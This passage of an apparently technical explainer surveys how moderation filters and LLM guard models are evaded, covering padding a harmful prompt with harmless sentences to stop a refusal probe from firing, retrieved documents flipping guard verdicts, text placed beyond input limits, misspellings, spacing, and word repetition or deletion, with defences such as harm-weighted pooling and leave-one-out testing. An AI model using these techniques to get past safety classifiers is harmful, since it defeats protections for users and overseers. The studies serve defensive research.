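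Adding more of this harmless text brings the average closer to −4 but never below it, so a threshold of −5 would catch the harmful sentence no matter how much padding surrounded it. But it would also block a text made up entirely of those harmless sentences, which averages −4. A lower threshold helps only if ordinary harmless texts score well below padded harmful ones.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found a system in which harmless added text hid a harmful message. Their detector was a linear probe, a simple weighted sum, inside the language model Falcon-Mamba-7B rather than a separate moderation filter. The probe used the model's internal numbers for the prompt, averaged over all its tokens. For a weighted sum, this gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores. If the result was above the threshold, the software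 adjusted the model's internal numbers throughout its reply to make it refuse.

The researchers then added harmless sentences after harmful prompts. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave a reply that Llama Guard judged unsafe.

| Harmless sentences added | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 6 | 67% |
| 8 | 90% |

Nearly all of this effect occurred because the probe didn't fire, so nothing triggered a refusal, though the model was still able to refuse. The probe fired on 81 percent of the prompts with four added sentences, 30 percent with six, and 6 percent with eight.

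The probe missed padded harmful prompts because its threshold was too high. Harmful prompts scored 7.86 on average without padding and −3.8 with it, still far above the −23.69 for harmless prompts. Bosco and Srinivasan lowered the threshold to −18, where the probe wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts. It then flagged every harmful prompt they tested, even with 256 added sentences, and its score levelled off near 0.

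Harmless prompts score around −24, but harmless sentences added after a harmful request keep the average near 0. This is probably because the model processes text in order, so its internal numbers for the added sentences still reflect the harmful request before them. If so, the result may not hold when harmless text comes before the request, which the dilution test did not include. Bosco and Srinivasan also acknowledge that someone could push the average below the new threshold by choosing additions with unusually low scores.

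Their other remedy changes how the probe combines the scores. Harm-weighted pooling gives each token a share of the total that depends on how harmful it looks:

$$s_{\text{pool}} = \sum_t a_t s_t \qquad\qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\tau s_t}}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}$$

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is the score of token *t*, *a<sub>t</sub>* is its share, and *τ* controls how strongly high scores dominate. If *τ* is 0, every token has the same share and the result is the plain average. As *τ* grows, the result approaches the maximum. In the example with sentence scores of 8 and −4, adding eight harmless sentences gives 7.999 when *τ* is 1, compared with −2.7 for the plain average.

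In the actual test, the harm-weighted score stayed at 57 with up to 256 added sentences, above a threshold of 6 that again flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts. Bosco and Srinivasan call the method immune to dilution by construction, which is slightly too strong, because the pooled score in the sentence example still falls to 0 when *k* reaches 2*e*<sup>12*τ*</sup>. This takes about 325,000 sentences if *τ* is 1, but only seven if *τ* is 0.1. The protection therefore depends on choosing a large enough *τ*, but a larger *τ* also makes the method more sensitive to a single mistaken score, as the maximum is.

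The appendix doesn't give the number of prompts in the dilution test, and the results come from one language model. But the general idea has other support. Bosco and Srinivasan point to a probe for Google's Gemini models that uses the highest token score so that a long harmless context can't hide a short harmful passage.

### Guard models with documents in front of them

A guard model writes a verdict instead of averaging scores, which might help it ignore irrelevant text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a setting where nobody is trying to evade the filter. Many chatbots look up documents related to a question and insert them into the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A guard model that checks the complete prompt receives those documents along with the user's question.

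The researchers combined each of 6,795 harmful questions with five passages from Wikipedia, then compared the verdicts of five guards with and without the passages. Three guards were versions of Llama Guard, and two were OpenAI's gpt-oss models instructed to act as guards. The verdict changed in 3 to 24 percent of cases, depending on the guard, and in 10.9 percent on average.

These figures include changes in both directions, so they are not evasion rates. On average, 72 percent of the changes made a correct verdict incorrect. Llama Guard 4 did worst. It changed 24 percent of its verdicts, and about 90 percent of those changes were from correct to incorrect. The added passages alone therefore caused it to miss more than a fifth of all the harmful questions.

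A single passage caused most of the changes, and for most guards, going from one to ten added little, so the pattern doesn't look like averaging. Random passages also caused changes, fewer than relevant ones in three of the guards but more in the other two.

The passages also changed the verdict in about 14 percent of cases when the researchers tested 1,569 harmless questions that sound dangerous. Two thirds of these changes corrected a false positive, so in both experiments the encyclopaedia text mostly moved verdicts towards "safe". According to She and colleagues, guards may associate informative text with safety or default to "safe" when the input becomes more complicated. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

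This makes the effect easy to overlook. An operator who looked only at complaints about wrongly blocked questions would see fewer of them, even while the guard was missing more harmful questions.

Guards that checked replies also changed their verdicts, in 8.4 percent of cases on average, when the prompt shown with the same reply included the passages. The researchers examined 150 of these changes by hand and judged that 64 percent made the verdict worse. A guard's stability on prompts did not predict its stability on replies. The smaller gpt-oss model was the second most stable of the five on prompts but the least stable on replies.

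Telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced the number of verdict changes in several cases. But for four of the five guards checking prompts, it increased the proportion of changes that made the verdict wrong. More reasoning helped the larger gpt-oss model only slightly, cutting changes by about half a percentage point on prompts and 1.5 points on replies. The smaller one often used up its tokens on reasoning and never reached a verdict.

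### Text beyond the length limit

Added text can also hide a message by pushing it past the filter's input limit. Every neural filter has one; LeanGuard's, for example, is 512 tokens. If a text is longer, the software may cut off the rest, split the text into pieces or reject it. If it keeps only the first 512 tokens and someone writes "You are an idiot" after 600 tokens of holiday news, the filter scores only holiday news. Lowering the threshold or taking the maximum doesn't help, because the filter never scored the insult.

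If the insult comes first, the same cut-off helps the filter, because the holiday news can lower the score only until the input is full. The most resistant classifier in *No offence, Bert* passed the test this way. It was still flagging the insult when it reached its limit at 252 added words.

Length limits also affected the study of retrieved documents. The researchers left Llama Guard 2 out of their tests with eight or more passages because most of the combined prompts were too long for it. Neither study tested how often a harmful message gets through when it is placed beyond the limit. That rate would depend on the surrounding software as much as on the model.

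The risk is greatest where the recipient can take in more text than the filter. Posts on social networks with a cap of a few hundred characters may never reach a filter's limit. A language model often accepts prompts many times longer than a small filter in front of it can, so it can answer a request that the filter never processed. Splitting long texts into overlapping pieces and acting on the highest score lets the filter cover the whole text, but it has to run several times per text, and each extra piece adds another chance of a false positive.

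## What do misspellings, spaces and line feeds change?

Harmless added text changes a filter's final sum or average, but misspellings and misplaced spaces take effect earlier, when the filter divides the text into units and looks up each one. An altered word may not match any unit the filter has information about. If a word-weight filter has no entry for "idoit" or "xqzzt", it gives "You are an idoit" and "You are an xqzzt" the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

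How much a misspelling disrupts a filter depends largely on the size of the units of text it analyzes. One wrong letter can stop a filter from recognizing a whole word, but it leaves nearly all the single letters and some of the longer letter sequences unchanged.

### One word in four kinds of filter

The table below follows "idiot" through five edits, using two toy vocabularies. The word vocabulary contains only "you", "are", "an" and "idiot". The subword vocabulary contains "idiot", "an", "ani", "id", "it", "ot", and every single letter and digit. The tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, reads each word from left to right and always takes the longest piece in the vocabulary that matches. *Between words and characters* (2021), a history of tokenisation, describes this as the method used by WordPiece, BERT's tokeniser.

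The last column counts sequences of one to five neighbouring characters. "Idiot" has 15 of them: five single letters, four pairs, three triples, two runs of four, and the whole word.

| Text | Blocklist entry "idiot" | Word vocabulary | Subword pieces | Character sequences that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | Match | idiot | idiot | 15 |
| idiiot | No match | unknown | id + i + i + ot | 11 |
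| 1diot | No match | unknown | 1 + d + i + ot | 10 |
| id iot | No match | unknown, unknown | id + i + ot | 9 |
| idoit | No match | unknown | id + o + it | 6 |
| anidiot | Match | unknown | ani + d + i + ot | 15 |

A blocklist that searches for a string of characters misses a listed word if anything inside the word is changed. It still finds "idiot" when the space before it is removed, as in "anidiot", but it would also find "ass" in "class". An operator can prevent that false positive by requiring a space or punctuation mark on each side of an entry, but then "anidiot" gets through.

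A filter with a word vocabulary usually replaces every word outside it with the same "unknown" token. This token gets a weight in training like any other, and the weight need not be zero. Gröndahl and colleagues found an example when they ran five hate speech classifiers on tweets that were offensive but not hateful. Four classifiers correctly did not flag between 23 and 40 percent of the tweets, and the fifth did not flag 89 percent. The fifth scored higher because it had learned to treat unknown words as a sign of harmless text, not because it was better at distinguishing rudeness from hate. Its vocabulary was so small that on average more than 40 percent of the words in each tweet were unknown.

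With a filter like that, a misspelling removes the insult's weight from the sum and adds a negative one. Suppose the toy filter gives unknown words a weight of −0.8. "You are an idoit" then scores −1.8, which converts to a probability of 0.14, lower than the 0.27 for a message of neutral words. A filter that gave unknown words a positive weight would raise the score of any message containing an unfamiliar foreign name or new slang word.

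Subword tokenisers largely avoid the unknown token by splitting unfamiliar words into smaller pieces. But the pieces "id", "o" and "it" also occur in thousands of harmless texts, so each is poor evidence of an insult on its own. The later layers of a neural classifier can learn to recombine them if the training data contained enough misspellings of that kind. The last row of the table shows a different failure, in which the text still contains "idiot" in full, but the tokeniser takes "ani" first and has only "diot" left to split.

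Character sequences survive better, though not always. A doubled letter leaves 11 of the 15 sequences intact. Swapping two letters in the middle of a short word leaves only six, and five of those are single letters, which occur in almost any sentence. Whether six are enough for the classifier to flag the text depends on the weights it has learned.

### Which tokenisers cope best?

Tokenisers differ in how they choose their pieces. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size. WordPiece also merges pieces, but chooses the merges that best fit the training text. Unigram starts with a very large set of possible pieces and removes the least useful ones. It then picks the most probable way to split the whole text, so it could divide "anidiot" into "an" and "idiot".

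Whether a misspelling has its own token also depends on the text used to build the tokeniser's vocabulary. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a tokeniser built on web pages may have a single token for the common typo "teh", while one built on carefully edited text probably won't. A popular misspelling of an insult can get its own token in the same way, and a classifier can then learn its meaning as easily as that of a correctly spelled word. An old, widely used misspelling may therefore be less effective at getting past a filter than a new one.

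*The TokenBreak Attack*, the security company HiddenLayer's summary of its own research, reports that manipulated words got past classifiers with BPE or WordPiece tokenisers but not those with Unigram. HiddenLayer recommends choosing Unigram.

Research on random errors complicates this advice. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, depending on the tokeniser, while deleting a whole word changed 1.0 to 1.7. Relative to word deletions, character edits changed the token sequence most with SentencePiece, a toolkit that often uses Unigram, and least with byte-level BPE.

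They also report that character edits disturb the tokens 4 to 10 times as much as word deletions at equal rates, such as replacing 10 percent of all characters or deleting 10 percent of all words. If every word has five letters, replacing 10 percent of the characters alters about 41 percent of the words. Much of the gap therefore comes from scattered character edits affecting so many words. When Tao and colleagues grouped the same number of changed characters into blocks of 12, the disturbance to the tokens fell by about half.

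The two findings can both be true because HiddenLayer tested deliberate changes on classifiers, while Tao and colleagues made random changes and counted how many tokens changed. That count is also a poor guide to what a filter will decide. A word edit moved a model's internal representation of the text about three times as far as a character edit that changed the same number of tokens. So the evidence doesn't support a general ranking of subword tokenisers for moderation.

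Tao and colleagues provide better evidence that small units help. They gave the same further training to three subword models and one that reads single characters, then had them rate how similar pairs of sentences were in meaning. With 10 percent of characters replaced, the character-based model kept 70 percent of its original performance, while the subword models kept 49 to 55 percent. With deleted words, all four kept between 85 and 90 percent.

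*TokSuite* comes closest to isolating the effect of the tokeniser. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models with the same design, mix of training data and starting values, but different tokenisers. They tested the models on simple multiple-choice questions in five languages, with changes that native speakers chose because real users might make them. Two unconventional tokenisers held up much better than the standard subword ones: ByT5, which reads bytes and has a vocabulary of only 259 tokens, and TokenMonster, which looks ahead and revises how it splits the text.

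ByT5 did well even though its model was trained on less text. Each model was trained on the same number of tokens, which came to about 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5 and 471 for the tokeniser of Google's Gemma-2. The pattern also held for larger models, so using a larger subword model may not solve the problem. Spelling errors and similar noise harmed performance more in the other languages than in English, and all the tokenisers handled unusual Unicode formatting, such as letters inside circles, poorly.

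A misspelling removes information and changes how the text is split into tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) isolates the effect of the split by leaving the text unchanged and splitting it into unusual tokens. Performance generally fell as the tokens became smaller, so fragmentation does some harm even when every letter is correct. *Broken-Token* (2025), an unrelated study, treats fragmentation as a sign of disguised text and measures it by counting characters per token.

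Some fragments are also harder for a model to use than others. BPE creates certain pieces only as steps toward longer ones. These pieces rarely appear in ordinary text, so the model is trained on few examples of them, but a misspelling can make them appear. *LiteToken* (2026) removes them from the vocabulary. In a test with such fragments, this cut an already small loss of performance from 1.78 to 0.82 percent for the language model Qwen-3-8B, and from 0.98 to 0.29 percent for the larger Qwen-3-32B.

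Apart from HiddenLayer's tests, these experiments measured general language ability. Small edits can matter more in filtering, where a verdict can depend on a single word. Gröndahl and colleagues, like most researchers who study moderation, report averages over whole test sets, which can hide changes in individual results. Tran found that swapping words such as "their" and "there" left language models' overall accuracy almost unchanged, yet about fifty answers changed on each model, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. A filter could likewise catch as many harmful messages after an edit as before, but different ones.

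### Words against characters

Gröndahl and colleagues tested spelling and spacing changes on the same seven hate speech classifiers they had used to test added words. They edited the hateful texts in four ways. One program misspelled words of four or more letters by swapping two letters. It never moved the first or last letter, because research on reading suggests that changes in the middle of a word interfere less with reading. Another replaced letters with similar-looking digits, a third put a space inside each content word, and the last removed every space.

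The table gives the F1 score for the hateful class.

| Classifier | Training texts | Before | Letters swapped | Digits for letters | Spaces added | All spaces removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, characters | Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Simple neural network, characters | Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| CNN+GRU, words | Tweets, hateful or not | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
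| CNN+GRU, words | Tweets, racist or sexist or neither | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| CNN+GRU, words | Tweets about refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| LSTM, words | Tweets, racist or sexist or neither | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Logistic regression, words | Tweets, hateful, offensive or neither | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

Removing all spaces cut the scores of all five word-based classifiers to 0.01 or below. Without spaces, a whole message becomes one long unknown word, so the classifiers gave every such message the same label, "not hateful". If they had learned to associate unknown words with hate, they would have caught every hateful message without spaces and wrongly flagged every harmless one. Their design makes them unable to tell these messages apart, but the near-zero scores in the last column also depend on what they happened to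 learn about unknown words.

The character-based classifiers fell from 0.75 to about 0.55, which means that they caught 38 and 35 percent fewer hateful texts.

Removing spaces hurt these two classifiers, but adding them had no effect. Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that spaces are useful evidence because they show where words begin and end. A character-based classifier can weight "ass" after a space differently from the same letters in "class", but it loses this distinction when the spaces are removed.

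Counting sequences of up to five characters supports this explanation. Removing a space from the middle of a long text destroys the 15 sequences that contain it, while adding one destroys only the ten that ran across that point. The count doesn't explain why added spaces did no measurable harm, but the Wikipedia comments were fairly long, and the surviving sequences were apparently enough for the filter.

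Digits hurt every word-based classifier more than swapped letters did, probably because the swaps skipped words of two or three letters and digits could change those too. Both edits hurt the character-based classifiers about equally.

Gröndahl and colleagues conclude that character-based classifiers protect better against these edits. The mechanism supports this conclusion, but the classifiers also differed in their training data. Both character-based classifiers had trained on Wikipedia comments and all five word-based ones on tweets, so some of the difference in results may come from the texts. Because the comments are longer, they usually contain more evidence of abuse, whether a classifier uses characters or words.

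The researchers didn't test whether people could read the results, either. They concede that text without spaces is much harder to read, but argue that a determined reader can still recover it. "Youareanidiot" is easy enough, but a long paragraph without spaces would take real effort, and someone advertising to strangers can't count on them to make it.

### Perspective in 2017 and 2018

Published results about misspellings can go out of date within a year or two, as happened with Perspective. On 24 February 2017, soon after Perspective's demonstration website opened, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues took nine rude comments from the site's examples and doubled or swapped letters in the rude words, put dots inside them, or spaced out their letters. The original comments scored between 0.79 and 0.91, and the edited versions scored between 0.02 and 0.20 (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built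 for Detecting Toxic Comments*, 2017).

The nine comments were demonstrations rather than a random sample. They show that a small edit could work on very different insults, but not how often a first attempt would have succeeded. Hosseini and colleagues describe a writer who tries different changes until one works, and they note that Perspective handled random changes to rude words somewhat better.

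Other observations in the study suggest that Perspective depended heavily on recognising whole words. It missed insults whose spelling it didn't recognise. Most misspelled and random words got the same score, 0.34, as they would if the system replaced them all with one unknown token. An edit that worked on a word in one sentence usually worked on it in others. Perspective also flagged harmless sentences that contained an insult it recognised, and adding "not" made little difference. "It's stupid and wrong" scored 0.89, and "It's not stupid and wrong" scored 0.83.

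In *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (January 2018), Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano ran a larger test and found that the weakness was still there. They generated 1,000 altered versions of each of 24 toxic comments at two levels of intensity. The average score was below 0.5 for 18 of the comments at the lighter level and for 22 at the heavier level. Many of these versions had several changes in one word, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for Hosseini and colleagues' lighter edits. Mixed capitals no longer stopped Perspective from recognising words, probably because it converted the text to lower case first.

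Later in 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues repeated the nine edits from 2017. They also tried a combined edit that removed the spaces and added one friendly word.

| Edit made in 2017 | Original, 2017 | Edited, 2017 | Original, 2018 | Same edit, 2018 | No spaces plus a friendly word, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled letter | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Doubled letters and a dot | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
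| Swapped letters | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Dots | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Spaces between letters | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Dot | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Dot | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Dots | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Dot | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

By 2018, eight of the nine old edits scored above 0.5, so a filter with that threshold would have caught them. A threshold of 0.8 would have caught only three. The five comments altered only with dots averaged 0.61, and the other four averaged 0.86. Nine comments are too few to be sure, but the update seems to have helped more with misspellings than with punctuation inside words. Gröndahl and colleagues inferred the update from the scores and don't know what Jigsaw changed.

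The combined edit brought all nine comments below 0.40, Perspective's upper limit for the label "unlikely to be considered toxic". The researchers report no Perspective scores for either change alone, so it isn't clear how much the friendly word contributed. It seems to have added little against the two character-based classifiers in their own experiments, whose F1 scores were 0.54 and 0.56 with spaces removed, and 0.52 and 0.55 with the friendly word added as well.

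This history shows that an update can protect against the edits researchers have published but leave a related weakness open. Scores from 2017 or 2018 also don't describe the current service, because Lees and colleagues rebuilt the model in 2022. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, tested the updated service on a new collection of difficult toxic sentences and found shortcomings in several categories.

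### Line feeds

Some filters, like human readers, treat a line feed as a space between words. If the toy filter splits text at spaces and line feeds, "You are an" on one line and "idiot" on the next still produce the same four words and the same score of 3. BERT's standard tokeniser also treats a line feed as a space, so a classifier that uses it gets the same tokens whichever one separates the words. Adding a line feed inside "idiot" has the same effect on these filters as adding a space there.

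Other tokenisers keep the line feed as a separate token. According to Tran, line breaks mid-sentence, as in text pasted from an email, add tokens that fragment phrases. Tran also describes blank lines before and after a text as one of the more disruptive edits, because they shift the position of every later token. Both remarks are about language models' answers, though, and a filter's output may be less sensitive to these edits.

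Phrase rules are where a line feed most clearly makes a difference. Suppose a filter blocks the phrase "free prize" and receives this advertisement:

> Claim your free
> prize today

If a line feed separates "free" from "prize", a rule that requires exactly one space between the words won't match. A rule that allows any characters between them can also fail, because in many programming languages the symbol for "any character" doesn't include the line feed unless the programmer specifies it. This gap is easy to fix by having the rule accept any kind of white space, or by having the software turn line feeds into spaces before it checks the text.

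A combination rule that requires both words anywhere in the message would still work unless the software applies it to each line separately.

Scoring each line separately causes a similar problem for classifiers. Suppose the toy filter gives "free" and "prize" a weight of 0.8 each and all the other words in the advertisement a weight of zero. On one line, the text scores −1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 0.6, a probability of 0.65, and the filter blocks it. If a line feed separates the two words, each line scores −1 + 0.8 = −0.2, a probability of 0.45, and both pass. Taking the highest line score doesn't help, because neither line scores high enough to be blocked.

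Scoring each piece separately keeps harmless added text from hiding a harmful piece, but it also means that two mildly suspicious pieces don't count together. A filter can reduce both problems by scoring the pieces and the complete message, which takes more computation.

A strong word is much harder to hide with a line break between words. If the break comes before "idiot", the second line still contains the whole insult and scores 3. Such breaks are mainly a problem for filters when the harm comes from a combination of words, as it does in many advertisements and threats.

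There are reasons to expect line feeds to affect guard models, but little evidence that they do. A guard model usually receives a message inside a template that uses headings and line breaks to separate the policy, the conversation and the instructions, so extra line feeds may make it less clear where the message starts and ends. If a developer trained the guard mostly on one-line prompts, a message spread over six lines would also be unlike most of its training examples. We can't predict from this how often line feeds would change a guard's verdict, or in which direction.

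Few moderation tests measure the effect of line feeds alone. Gröndahl and colleagues added and removed spaces but not line feeds, and the spelling tests in *HateCheck* don't include line feeds either. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper on visual layout, Yang, Malloy and colleagues report that thirteen moderation systems detected under 1 percent of texts whose harmful meaning more than 86 percent of readers recognised. The layouts also involved other visual changes, so this figure doesn't show how often line feeds alone evade detection.

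A researcher could test this directly with little effort by taking harmful messages that a filter already catches, replacing one space in each with a line feed, and counting how many the filter then misses. Repeating the test with a double space instead of the line feed would show whether the line break itself matters or any unusual gap has the same effect.

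## What do repeating and removing words do?

Repeating or removing a whole word doesn't change the spelling of the words that remain, so a filter still recognises them. These edits work only if they change how many times the filter counts a word, or remove a word that its decision depended on.

### Counting every copy

A word-weight filter can count every copy of a word or record only whether it occurs. In the toy filter, "idiot" has a weight of +4, and "lovely" and "photos" have weights of −0.8 each. The table gives the score under both methods, with the probability in brackets.

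| Message | Every copy counts | Only presence counts |
|---|---|---|
| Lovely photos! You are an idiot | 1.4 (0.80) | 1.4 (0.80) |
| Lovely lovely lovely photos! You are an idiot | −0.2 (0.45) | 1.4 (0.80) |
| Lovely photos! You are an idiot idiot idiot | 9.4 (over 0.99) | 1.4 (0.80) |

If the filter counts every copy of a word, two more copies of "lovely" bring the insult's score below a threshold of 0.5. This is dilution with a single friendly word, so the writer needs to guess only one word with a negative weight. If the filter only checks whether a word is present, extra copies change nothing. Some filters use the logarithm of the count, so each extra copy has less effect than the one before.

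Repeating the insult is a poor way to evade either version, because the score rises or stays the same. In a filter that divides the total by the number of words, repeating a flagged word can lower the score, but only if the word is milder than the rest of the message. The word weights in "You are an idiot" average 1. Two more copies of "idiot" raise the average to 2, while two more copies of "are" lower it to 0.67. If "silly" has a weight of +0.5, "You silly idiot" averages 1.5 and "You silly silly silly idiot" averages 1.1.

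Software that cleans up text before the filter checks it may also treat repetition as noise. If it reduces a run of copies to one, the filter checks the original message. Repetition therefore helps the writer only if the software discards every copy or skips messages that look like gibberish.

Repeating a listed word doesn't get a text past a blocklist, because one match is enough. Repeating words can get a text past a rule that looks for a phrase, but only if the phrase has at least three words. "Free free prize prize" still contains "free prize", but "claim your your prize" no longer contains "claim your prize".

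### Tests of repetition

No published test appears to have repeated single words in harmful messages without making other changes. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2019) came closest in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*. They made a list of 50,000 words associated with toxic comments. A program then copied runs of unlisted words from each message and pasted them back into it. In a separate test, the program altered the spelling of the listed words.

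The table gives the share of toxic texts that two classifiers caught. One is based on BERT. The other, CDAE, is the researchers' own and tries to restore altered words from their context.

| Classifier | Texts | Unedited | Harmless words repeated | Toxic words respelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Wikipedia comments | 91% | 88% | 61% |
| BERT | Tweets | 72% | 65% | 31% |
| CDAE | Wikipedia comments | 89% | 81% | 64% |
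| CDAE | Tweets | 74% | 71% | 35% |

Repetition lowered the classifiers' scores by 3 to 8 percentage points, and respelling lowered them by 25 to 41. Kurita and colleagues say the gap arises because respelling removes the toxic signal, while repetition only dilutes it. The tweet test set had only 860 tweets, including harmless ones, so BERT's 7-point drop there amounts to about 20 tweets. The experiment also didn't test adding new harmless words of the same length, so it can't show whether repeating words had any effect beyond making the message longer.

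In tests on harmless text, some guard models flagged prompts more often when they contained more trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports how often these models wrongly flagged prompts containing one, two or three words typical of prompt injection, which is text written to override a language model's instructions. Granite flagged 1.8 percent of prompts with one such word and 10.6 percent of those with three. Qwen3Guard went from 0 to 3.5 percent and Llama Guard 4 from 0 to 2.7 percent. Two other guards flagged none of the prompts. The numbers are small (3.5 percent is only four prompts), and the test counted trigger words rather than copies of one word. Still, the results give no reason to think that repeating a flagged word would help evade these guards.

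### Removing the word that counts

Removing words works when a filter's score depends on a few words that the message doesn't need. In the toy filter, "Nobody likes you, idiot" scores 3, and the first three words have weights of zero. Removing "idiot" lowers the score to −1, so the message passes, but it is still hurtful without the insult.

Removing a word with a weight of zero doesn't change the toy filter's score, so shortening "You are an idiot" to "You idiot" doesn't help. Removing any one of the required words gets a message past a combination rule. For example, "Claim your prize today" passes a rule triggered only by "free" and "prize" together, and most readers would still assume the prize is free.

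The same reliance on single words causes false positives when someone adds a flagged word to harmless text. In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues added a common curse word to "You are great" and four other sentences and compared Perspective's scores before and after. The last column of the table converts each change in score to the toy filter's scale by reversing the logistic function.

| Original sentence | Original score | Score with curse word | Change on the toy filter's scale |
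|---|---|---|---|
| You are great | 0.03 | 0.82 | +5.0 |
| I love you | 0.02 | 0.77 | +5.1 |
| I am so tired | 0.06 | 0.85 | +4.5 |
| Food is amazing | 0.02 | 0.68 | +4.6 |
| Oh damn! | 0.64 | 0.96 | +2.6 |

The curse word added about the same amount to the score in each of the first four sentences, much as it would if every word had a fixed weight. The change was smaller in "Oh damn!" because the curse word replaced a milder one. Five hand-picked sentences can't show whether Perspective worked this way internally.

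Whether these scores are mistakes depends on the moderation policy. A children's website, for example, may want to block "I am [curse word] tired". Gröndahl and colleagues object only to treating the scores as a measure of hate, because none of the five sentences is hateful.

The figures are also out of date. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored a published collection of prompts with Perspective and found that many labels had changed since the collection's release. Prompts containing words such as "black", "white" and "sex" had often changed from toxic to non-toxic, which suggests that those words alone raised the score less than before. Many of the prompts whose scores had risen most contained slurs.

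### Leave-one-out testing

Developers can look for this kind of reliance by deleting each word of a text in turn and checking how far the score falls:

$$d_i = s(\text{text}) - s(\text{text without word } i)$$

For a filter that adds up word weights, *d<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of the deleted word. In "You are an idiot", it is 0 for the first three words and 4 for the last. The method takes one query for the full text and one with each word deleted, and it needs no access to the filter's internals. If the same few words account for most of a filter's verdicts, its developers need more harmful test messages that lack those words and more harmless ones that contain them.

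The method can miss a word's importance when another word has the same effect. Suppose "fool" also has a weight of +4. "You are an idiot and a fool" then has a probability above 0.99, and deleting either insult only lowers it to 0.95. Each word therefore appears to matter little, even though deleting both lowers the probability to 0.27. Deletion can also leave an ungrammatical sentence, and a neural classifier may respond to the broken grammar as well as to the missing word.

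Shapley values, which come from game theory, partly solve the first problem. They average a word's effect over many combinations of the other words being present or hidden, but this takes far more queries. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) used them to examine the mistakes of five commercial moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw. They masked words instead of deleting them. That part of the study took more than a million queries in July and August 2024.

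Names of groups, such as "gay" and "jews", contributed most to many of the false positives. Among the misses, positive words such as "lucky" and "health" lowered scores. The researchers read about a thousand of the misses and, depending on the service, attributed 19 to 28 percent to implied hate and 4 to 9 percent to positive words.

The services missed 22 to 75 percent of hateful texts in two collections of mostly implied hate, compared with 2 to 28 percent in two collections of explicit hate. Google's service had the lowest rate in each range, but it also flagged 39 to 77 percent of the harmless texts. The collections differ in more than explicitness, and a language model wrote one of the implicit ones. Even so, the pattern is what one would expect if the filters depend on words that signal hate. Only 0 to 3 percent of the misses involved unusual spelling, but these were existing texts,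 not messages edited to get past a filter.

### Deleting trigger words from harmless prompts

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested five prompt guards, which are filters that look for prompt injections, on 113 harmless prompts that each contained three words common in injections. They then removed all three words at once and ran the prompts again.

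| Prompt guard | Blocked with trigger words | Blocked without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues take the results as causal evidence that surface patterns, not intent, drive the guards' decisions. For trigger words, that is a reasonable reading of the ProtectAIv2 and PromptGuard2 results, because more than half of those guards' false positives disappeared when the words were removed. The other three guards still blocked most of the prompts they had blocked before. Trigger words are the smaller problem for FMOPS and Deepset, which also blocked about two thirds of ordinary harmless prompts.

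The study's headline claim is that adding a trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50 percent. That figure compares two different sets of prompts. LakeraGuard blocked 9.1 percent of the ordinary set and 58.5 percent of the set with three trigger words per prompt. Removing the words from the same prompts lowered the rate by only about 11 points, which is better evidence of the words' effect.

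A complete version of this test also needs control words, because a trigger word could raise the block rate simply by making the prompt longer or odder. Li and colleagues added either a trigger word or a random technical term of similar length to a harmless prompt. They report that the random terms did not raise the block rate.

A system can also react to a word only in certain contexts. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested language models trained with SecAlign, a method for resisting injected instructions, on harmless texts containing words such as "ignore" and "override". The models refused 3 to 7 percent of the everyday texts but 45 to 65 percent of those about computer security. The test used only 61 texts, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a developer who tested "ignore" only in everyday sentences would have missed the problem.

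### The Twitch audit

AutoMod, which checks chat messages on the live-streaming site Twitch, is the clearest case of a deployed filter relying on particular words. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) set up channels that nobody else could see and, in December 2024 and January 2025, had bots post messages there from four research collections. They turned on every discrimination and slur filter at its strictest setting.

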